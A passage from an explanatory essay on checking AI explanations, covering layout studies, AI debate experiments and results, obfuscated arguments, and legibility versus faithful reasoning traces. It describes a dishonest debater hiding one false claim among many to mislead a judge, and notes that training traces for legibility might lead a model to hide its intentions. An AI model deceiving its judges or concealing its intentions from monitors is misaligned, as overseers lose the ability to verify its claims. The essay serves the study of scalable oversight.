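All three interactive formats also repeated the key facts beside the solution and gave each quantity its own colour, so the experiment can't show which change helped. Nine in ten of the solutions in the collection contained a planted error, so someone who called every solution wrong would have been right about most of them, though they wouldn't have located the errors. The overall scores are therefore little help in judging how often a clear layout leads people to reject sound reasoning.

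*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proposes a related design in which each step is self-contained and gives a partial solution. A reader who finds a mistake can correct that step and keep the sound ones, and the model then writes a new answer from the revised steps. This could make a long explanation less tiring to check.

Layout best helps readers check an explanation when everything they need is on the page. A diagram can show that a solution adds two numbers it should have multiplied. Readers can't use one to check Answer C's false claim that bees put calcium carbonate into honey, and the diagram might make that account look more orderly. Splitting Answer B into coloured steps would only show how little it contains.

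### Letting an opponent look for the flaw

A reader who doesn't know where to look for errors could use help from someone who does. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a person or weaker model decides between them. Each debater is meant to show the judge where the other goes wrong. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for its assigned answer, right or wrong, so the judge hears only one side.

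In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In its debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each took three turns of at most 100 words.

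| Subject | What the judges saw | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 | One advocate | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology | One advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In both studies, debate improved accuracy but a single advocate did not. The COVID-19 result is firmer because the difference between debate and a single advocate was statistically significant. In the study by Carro and colleagues, judges in the debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve. The percentages are consistent with about 92 people in that group and 80 in the other, which would give the 9-point difference in final accuracy a margin of error of roughly 15 points. The researchers also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to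 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

Debate helped AI judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. A developer who replaced human judges with models to save money could lose the benefit of debate.

Debate seems to help most when the debaters can show the judge something new. Carro and colleagues note that debate beat a single advocate in earlier work where the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that without that advantage, debate did not significantly outperform asking a weak AI judge the question directly. This fits the idea that debate makes checking easier by pointing to evidence, so it helps less when the judge already has the evidence.

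An opponent could also point out that an explanation is empty, for example by asking what it would take for Answer B to be wrong. These experiments did not test that, because each debater defended a specific statement.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Debate relies on the honest side being able to find an error and explain it in time. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that a misleading argument can look plausible and need a very long rebuttal. The judge may lose patience and go by first impressions. In principle, more time would solve that problem.

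Obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes described in 2020, are worse. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) defines one as an argument that both debaters know is flawed, though neither can feasibly find the flaw. A dishonest debater breaks a false conclusion into many smaller claims, only one of which is false. With 100 claims, an honest debater who can only guess which to challenge has a 1% chance of picking the false one. If the guess is wrong, the judge checks a true claim and may conclude that the objection has failed.

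This can happen in a debate about whether a number is prime. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) notes that a computer can quickly tell whether a large number is prime, but that no known method finds its factors quickly. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. The debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into a hundred ranges and says of each, "There is no factor here." Exactly one of these statements is false. The opponent can run a quick test and learn that the number isn't prime, but can't tell which statement to challenge.

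In this example, the opponent could show the judge the test result instead. The danger is in questions with no such shortcut, where the opponent may have good reason to distrust the conclusion but be unable to identify a specific error. An obfuscated argument is an extreme case of text that takes too much work to check. Each step makes a definite claim, yet a reader could not find the false one even with more time, more patience or a clearer layout.

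*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes that the opponent estimate the probability of each smaller claim instead of trying to find the false one. The opponent can then cast doubt on an argument without locating its flaw. For example, if it gives each of 100 claims a 99% chance of being true, and the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The proposal is theoretical, and people would still have to judge the result.

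### Private reports stay private

None of these methods lets a reader check a claim such as "I considered preservatives first and ruled them out" just by reading. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets someone verify a solution, from an account of how the model reached it. A legible solution may include none of the model's actual reasoning.

Kim and Lee call their translator's output "faithful" if it ends with the same answer as the solver, and 99.8% of translations did. But a translation could meet that standard with a completely different argument from the solver's. The reader may get a good reason to accept the answer without learning how the solver found it.

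A developer might read a model's reasoning trace to find out what the model is trying to do. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training the trace to be legible might encourage the model to hide its intentions, which is one reason they suggest a separate translator to make the trace readable. Developers could then train the translator for legibility without training the original trace for it, but they would still need other evidence that the trace matched the model's computation.
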